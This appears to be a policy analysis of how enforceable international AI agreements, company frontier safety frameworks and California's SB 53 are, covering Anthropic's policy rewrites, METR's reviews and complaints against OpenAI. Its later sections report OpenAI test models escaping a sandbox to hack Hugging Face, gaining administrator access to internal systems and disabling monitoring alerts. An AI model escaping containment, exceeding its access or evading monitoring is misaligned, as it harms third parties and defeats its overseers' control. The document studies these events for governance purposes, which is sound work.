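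The convention's duties are binding but very general. In the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party must "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, accountability, privacy and equality, but on reliability it need only act "as appropriate". Its measures on risk must take account of how severe and how likely a harm is, and must require testing before an AI system's first use "where appropriate". Each party must also assess for itself whether a ban or moratorium is needed on uses it considers incompatible with human rights. The list of features for risk management could support a medium score on precision, but low seems fairer because nearly any state with some regulation of AI could claim to comply.

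The word "maintain" means a state can comply without changing anything. The European Union's ratification is an example. In a declaration reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU undertook to apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act. The EU had adopted that law in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. Ratification may make the law harder to weaken later, but it did not obviously require anything new of developers.

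Several exclusions matter for catastrophic risk. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a dangerous, unreleased model might therefore fall largely outside the convention. Even for released models, each party may choose between applying the convention's principles directly to private companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

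Monitoring under the AI convention is weak because the parties monitor one another. Each must report on its own activities within two years of joining, and "periodically" after that, to a conference of the parties' representatives. The conference may make recommendations and help with the "friendly settlement of disputes", but it can't penalise anyone. The Council of Europe's older human rights convention delegates more authority, to a court in Strasbourg whose judgments bind governments. The AI convention does require each party to let affected people complain to its own authorities, but the state decides what powers those authorities have.

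The convention is also not yet in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch government listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) also recorded. The 26 November version of the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) showed no further action on the convention that month.

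The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Until then, the duties behind its high score for obligation do not bind any government.

### What later summits added and dropped

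The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations at the Seoul summit had also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including the risk that a model helps someone build biological or chemical weapons. Shared thresholds would have filled the largest gap in the company commitments, which let developers set their own.

The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 focused on making AI inclusive and sustainable, with attention to access, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. A year later, a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI won much broader support at a summit in New Delhi. Companies also made new voluntary commitments there to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These commitments may be worthwhile, but neither summit gave companies a new task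 on catastrophic risk with a deadline, as Seoul had.

The Dumfries House Principles came from outside this series of summits. King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, then developed a text with them in confidence and published ten principles on 4 December. According to the summary in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), these include calls for caution at the frontier, for humans to stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and for a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens.

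It isn't clear which companies have agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that named Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies only as participants in the work, and Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the principles carry no list of signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne said "we welcome" the principles, which falls short of a promise to follow them. This matters because an outsider can't attribute a breach to a company that never clearly accepted the rule.

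The principles score low on precision, obligation and delegation, and the foundation said they aim "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Some of the detail under the headings is more precise. According to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico, the accountability principle calls for a right to appeal to a person against the most serious decisions involving AI, in fields such as health and justice. An outsider could check whether a hospital offers such an appeal, but the duty would fall mainly on the hospital, not the model's developer, and it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

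### Whether vague statements build institutions

Defenders of these statements can reply that they shouldn't be judged by their enforceability. A loose text can bring in governments that would refuse a strict one, get them used to working together, and lead them to build the institutions that stricter rules will need. China and the United States both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, though it's hard to imagine them agreeing in 2023 to inspections of each other's developers. But governments can refuse vague texts too, as the United States and Britain did in Paris.

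National AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models and study their risks, are a good test of this argument. The United States announced its institute at the Bletchley summit, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada created theirs over the following year or so. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and an international network of institutes first met in San Francisco that November.

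The order of events weakens the case that the declaration itself led to the institutes. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the UK institute on 26 October 2023, about a week before the summit. It grew out of a taskforce he had set up earlier that year. The American announcement came during the summit, so the declaration can hardly have prompted it. The text also refers only to "developing relevant public sector capability and scientific research", not to creating institutes.

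The summits themselves probably mattered more than the wording of their statements. Governments want something to announce at a summit, so the date serves as a deadline, much as the Paris summit gave companies a deadline for publishing their safety frameworks. The later institutes are better evidence for the defenders, because their founders could copy a British model and join a network that the summits had helped to create. Some of these governments might have set up similar bodies anyway, given how quickly AI was advancing.

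The institutes employ people who can test a model for dangerous capabilities, which few governments could do before 2023. But the summit statements are not law and gave the institutes no right to demand access to a model, as the British institute found when developers were slow to provide it. The institutes' remit also depends on the government of the day. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission more focused on standards and competitiveness.

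The reply is partly right, because the summits helped to create expertise that a regulator could use. But three years after Bletchley, they have not produced a binding agreement on catastrophic risk, whereas governments took only two years to add precise rules to their vague convention on the ozone layer. According to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, now hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to negotiate a global agreement on AI, for leaders to ratify at a summit in Manchester. The summit is due in November 2027, and Thesis9 reports that Burnham has warned that waiting until then would be too slow.

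## Companies' own frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. The Seoul signatories promised to publish these frameworks, which are far more detailed than any pledge to a government. But each company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can change the text. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026. Those revisions show fairly clearly how a company responds when its own rules become hard to keep.

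### Thresholds, tests, safeguards and decisions

Most frameworks use if-then promises. The company names a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and tests whether any of its models has reached it. If one has, the company must have a particular safeguard in place. If the safeguard isn't ready, someone has to decide whether to stop training, hold back the release or go ahead anyway.

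*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal framework based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses one measure of danger and one of how well its safeguards work, and sets a cut-off for each. In the earlier example of a biological-weapons trial, the danger measure would be the gap in scores, and the safeguard measure could be the share of dangerous requests that the company's filters block. If the gap exceeds 10 points, the filters must block 99.9% of attempts by a hired team of attackers, or the company holds the model back.

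In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic activated them as a precaution in May 2025, without being sure that any model had crossed the threshold. As Anthropic (2026) later explained, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

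Anthropic's filters are reasonable evidence that a framework can change conduct. They cost money to build and run, outsiders can probe them, and Anthropic says it developed them to comply with its policy. It might have built something similar anyway to avoid a scandal, though perhaps later.

### How much twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling" from the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

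| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from older industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive specifically responsible for risk. Even the highest scores for risk analysis were low, but that is probably because nobody yet has good methods for measuring some of these dangers.

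The most important finding for enforceability is that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The frameworks therefore tend to be vaguest where compliance would burden the company most. A typical framework scores low on precision, medium on obligation and low on delegation.

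Like the scores for the White House pledges, these percentages measure what companies' documents say, not how the companies behave. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that it has since rewritten.

### Rewriting a promise instead of breaching it

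In October 2024 Anthropic listed ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. One round of tests had finished three days past the promised three-month interval, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, which seems plausible. It extended the interval to six months in the new version, saying the shorter one had led to rushed work.

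Only a precise rule can be breached by three days, and outsiders learned of Anthropic's breach only because the company disclosed it. The same update replaced tests the company had specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. This change may be better science, since fixed tests go out of date, but it makes a breach harder to identify.

Later revisions raised the same difficulty. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, so theft by a few employees added little risk. The argument may well be right, but a company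 that had failed to meet the old standard in time could have made the same change, and an outsider would have struggled to tell which had happened.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification, though Anthropic keeps a change log with reasons. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. By contrast, the 1963 test ban treaty requires a government to give three months' notice before withdrawing.

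The trust is a more serious check than an ordinary advisory board. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, a November 2026 amendment to its share-sale filing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested, with the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. They could in principle replace a board that weakened the policy too far. But they are part of the company's own governance, and members of the public cannot ask them for a ruling.

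### What version 3.0 removed and added

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. In practice, this was a promise to pause if safety work fell behind. From October 2024, however, Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise and separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

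Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The most likely situation, in which several close rivals have uneven safeguards, fits neither. Like every company, Anthropic remains free to pause at any time, and it says it would strongly consider doing so.

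| Change in version 3.0 | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No general promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards | None on obligation, which was already low. The policy demands less. |
| A Risk Report every three to six months, covering set topics | Precision rises, because outsiders can check the date and the contents. |
| A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are not "hard commitments" | Little. Anthropic grades itself and may revise the goals. |
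| External review of a Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions | Delegation stays low until both conditions are met, then rises to medium. |

The overall score was low, medium, low both before and after Anthropic rewrote its framework, because the scale does not measure stringency. Anthropic became more precise about what it would publish but much less demanding about when it would stop.

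California now allows fines against developers that violate their own frameworks, which might also have increased obligation. However, Anthropic handles such laws in separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in April, gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose each time it redacts part of a public report. Both changes make it harder for management to control what outsiders learn, though neither lets an outsider decide whether Anthropic has complied.

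### Whether a company should bind itself alone

Anthropic defends the rewrite by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do together. If three companies were about equally advanced and the most careful one paused for a year, the other two would continue and the world would face nearly the same danger. The company most willing to spend on safety would also lose influence over the technology and the ability to study the newest models. On this view, an unconditional pause could make the world less safe.

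Anthropic also doubted that it could keep the old promise. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it said this would defeat their purpose. It had hoped that governments would act as models approached dangerous thresholds, but by 2026 they had done much less than it expected.

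Another argument for making the consequences of crossing a threshold less severe is that a company decides for itself whether it has crossed one, usually on ambiguous evidence. If crossing it would mean months of delay, managers have a strong motive to find reasons to conclude that it hasn't happened yet. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its main threshold for AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. A company can more easily be honest about crossing a threshold if doing so triggers reports and reviews instead of a halt.

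Critics answer that a company isn't bound by a promise it can rewrite. The old commitment was supposed to matter precisely when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models approached the thresholds where it might have applied. Every leading developer can also make the collective-action argument at the same time, citing the others as the reason it can't stop.

The critics have the stronger case on enforceability. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would be a mistake, but that doesn't explain why it should be the only judge of when rivals have made a pause pointless. It could have kept the promise and let an independent body waive it when competition required. Anthropic partly accepts this, writing in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties with authority over all the relevant developers to decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

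### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for rivals

Two of Anthropic's main rivals wrote their own exceptions for competition into their frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

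The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says the company's own adoption may depend on whether others follow. Under this clause, the company could decline to adopt them without any particular event occurring first and without announcing its decision.

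OpenAI's clause is the most useful to an outsider because a company that quietly lowered its safeguards would breach it. Anthropic's is better on internal approval, since the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. It also commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost would be similar.

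None of the three clauses gives an outsider the authority to decide whether rivals are less careful. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. Even under OpenAI's stricter wording, a company can lower its standards to just above those of its least careful rival.

### METR and the research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic's revised policy faced its first major test, over whether AI was speeding up AI research. The policy's threshold is met if the company's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met by "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as observing or expecting AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause of much of the increase.

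Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a year at double speed would have to match that. Anthropic revised this part of the definition in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes.

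In May, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that the staff survey was small and poorly suited to the question, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

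METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

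On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

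The policy scores medium rather than high on precision because "double the rate of progress" is less precise than it sounds. Two informed parties looked at much of the same private evidence and described the result differently. Anthropic has the discretion to judge whether 1.97 counts as two when the plausible range is so wide.

### How independent the reviews were

METR's reviews provided the public with information that no company pledge had produced before, but Anthropic set the terms, which varied considerably within three weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report, under an agreement that predated access terms Anthropic had since announced. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked without pay and contributed a summary to Anthropic's documentation of the model.

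| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal Risk Report | Veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions. |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Internal research data, test scores for unreleased models, staff interviews | Redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. |
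| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | The model itself, through an interface, and some company information | Review and edit METR's draft. METR approved the final version. |

The October review is low on delegation because Anthropic had a veto, even though the company did not use it. The November assessment had better terms, because METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and explain whether its findings depended on them. But Anthropic could still refuse individual requests for data, and METR did not get to use the unreleased models. Anthropic's policy also did not require the assessment, so future managers could decline to repeat it.

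Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a good safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could intensify the race. But readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, and METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the full report. That would let someone check the reasoning without revealing it to rivals.

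Anthropic discloses more than it has to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was sceptical of these reports until the August one revealed alarming facts that the company could have withheld.

Employees who deal with evaluators may face risks themselves. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. The three dispute its account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had objected to the manner of communicating with METR.

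### What followed from crossing the threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

METR's work probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying that the threshold had not yet been crossed, but the timing does not prove that METR caused the statement. Anthropic had privately considered the threshold plausibly crossed in August, and it had newer models by November. It was also preparing to sell shares, which made a misleading statement legally risky. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these factors mattered.

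The policy does not require Anthropic to stop anything once it crosses the threshold, unless one of the two situations involving competitors applies. Its plans for this level include ambitious research into security against the most capable attackers. The company also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or misconduct. It plans to check its models' behaviour systematically, and to test its safeguards with internal attacks that find more weaknesses than its outside bug hunters do. Outsiders can check very little of this except through the Risk Reports.

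The firmest new duty is external review. When a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has redactions that matter to its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must protect confidential information, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. This duty would raise the policy's score to low, medium, medium.

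The filing's wording leaves a gap, however, because the duty depends on Anthropic concluding that a particular model has crossed the threshold. A statement based on future models may not amount to that conclusion. Anthropic could therefore say that it has met the threshold even though no model covered by its next report, due by February 2027, counts as highly capable.

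## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws that require developers to publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Only SB 53 has a record so far, which includes two complaints that OpenAI broke the law and one serious incident that state officials said the law did not cover.

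### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

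| Duty of a large developer | What the law settles | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Ten topics to address | The thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Publish a report with each new model | The timing, and that it must summarise risk assessments and their results | How much detail to give and, within limits, what to redact |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A deadline of 15 days | Whether an event qualifies, at least at first |
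| Send the same office summaries of risks from internal use | A three-month interval by default | Another "reasonable" schedule, if it prefers one |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance | An exception for reasonable statements in good faith | What to say beyond the required documents |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

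Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is about 0.02% of the $4.6 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for 2025.

SB 53 is unusual because the company writes most of the rule that the state then enforces. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. It also reports that, to reduce opposition, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

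A company can also change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a developer weakens a testing rule on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March that would have failed the old test, and publishes the new rule on 30 March. The developer appears to have met the deadline, although nobody outside the company could have known which rule applied on the day of the release. The attorney general could argue that only a published rule counts, but the statute doesn't clearly say so. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter because it requires publication by the day a change takes effect.

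*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does bar developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing serious risks if they reasonably report a violation or a specific danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on it. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

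### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous sentence

The law penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the first public complaint came about five weeks after it took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, said the company's Preparedness Framework therefore called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

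OpenAI denied any breach, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It added that its tests and experts had found that the model lacked this ability. But OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

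Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that he did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That seems like good practice, since a company that interprets its rule on release day already knows which reading would allow the release.

The legal effect is less clear. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failures to follow a framework, so an honest misreading of its framework would not automatically excuse OpenAI. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they may also hesitate to penalise someone under an unclear rule. No court has yet decided which approach suits a framework.

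The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action appears to have followed. A vague sentence in the company's own document was enough to leave the first alleged breach unresolved for the rest of the year.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said this did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a "critical safety incident" makes their conclusion understandable. It has four parts:

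- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour.

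The breach involved a loss of control, but there were no known deaths or injuries and no sign of damage near $1 billion. Only the fourth part requires no actual harm, but it does require deceiving the developer, which isn't quite the same as escaping unnoticed. Someone could still argue that the fourth part applies because the models evaded OpenAI's monitoring deceptively and a test of hacking skill was not designed to elicit an escape.

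The committee's analysis shows that late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm". This makes the definition more precise and spares companies from reporting minor faults, but it also excludes many near misses, which may be the state's only warning of a catastrophe.

OpenAI itself disclosed the breach, then in August asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the request as the first from a major AI lab to change the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection of developers' internal systems.

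OpenAI's proposed definition would cover an attack on Hugging Face but could miss attacks on a developer's own systems. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. Such an attack might matter more for catastrophic risk than stealing another company's data, because those systems help the developer keep control of its models.

SB 53's reporting rule did not stop the state from acting. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's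 unfair competition law and public nuisance statute, both much older and broader than SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and failed to follow its internal policies. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

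OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The older laws are far vaguer than SB 53's list of incidents, so they could apply to an event that SB 53's drafters had not provided for. They also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, while SB 53 provides only for penalties. But, as with the Sherman Act, the vagueness means that a developer learns what "public nuisance" covers only after the event.

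SB 53 could still support a claim in the case under California's unfair competition law, which covers "unlawful" business practices and can be invoked when another statute is breached. Failing to follow a published framework might count as such a breach even if the resulting incident was not reportable. SB 53 also provides that its duties do not limit remedies under other laws.

Later events may test the fourth part of the incident definition more directly. According to Bonta's suit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this deceptively, the main remaining question would be whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public can't easily learn whether OpenAI reported this behavior to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 1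 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the information combined and the names removed.

### Missing risk tiers for Astra

The September complaint concerned a much clearer promise. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. The company said it would assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards.

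The Midas Project found no such tiers in the documentation for the June preview of GPT-5.6, the full July release of GPT-5.6 or the September release of GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and, when it releases a model, to publish summaries of the assessments "conducted pursuant to" that framework. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

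OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI's answer therefore does not explain why it gave no rating for that risk two months after its models had escaped a test.

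OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately. That would rebut the claim that it ignored its framework, but not the claim that it left required summaries out of its reports. The attorney general has not announced a penalty over the missing tiers. If he sought one, the amount would depend on how a court counted violations. The maximum would be $3 million if the court counted each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted the four missing tiers for each release separately, for a total of 12 violations.

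This complaint is much easier to judge than February's because OpenAI's promise was precise. Anyone can look for four ratings in a public document, so the Midas Project did not need access to the company's models. The state could also ask OpenAI to produce the assessments.

### Whether binding rules make frameworks vaguer

SB 53 gives developers an incentive to promise less. A developer that promises to block 99.9% of attacks on its filters breaches its framework if it blocks 99.8%, while one that promises "appropriate" filters has probably complied at either rate. The $1 million penalty adds little to this incentive. A public finding that the developer broke the law could cost it far more by damaging its reputation and helping other plaintiffs, so its lawyers have a good reason to remove numbers from the framework.

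OpenAI's compliance document is more specific than its voluntary Preparedness Framework in one respect, because it includes ratings for loss of control that the framework lacks. However, SB 53 may not be the reason. The document's four categories match those in the European Union's code of practice, and one of them, harmful manipulation, does not appear in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

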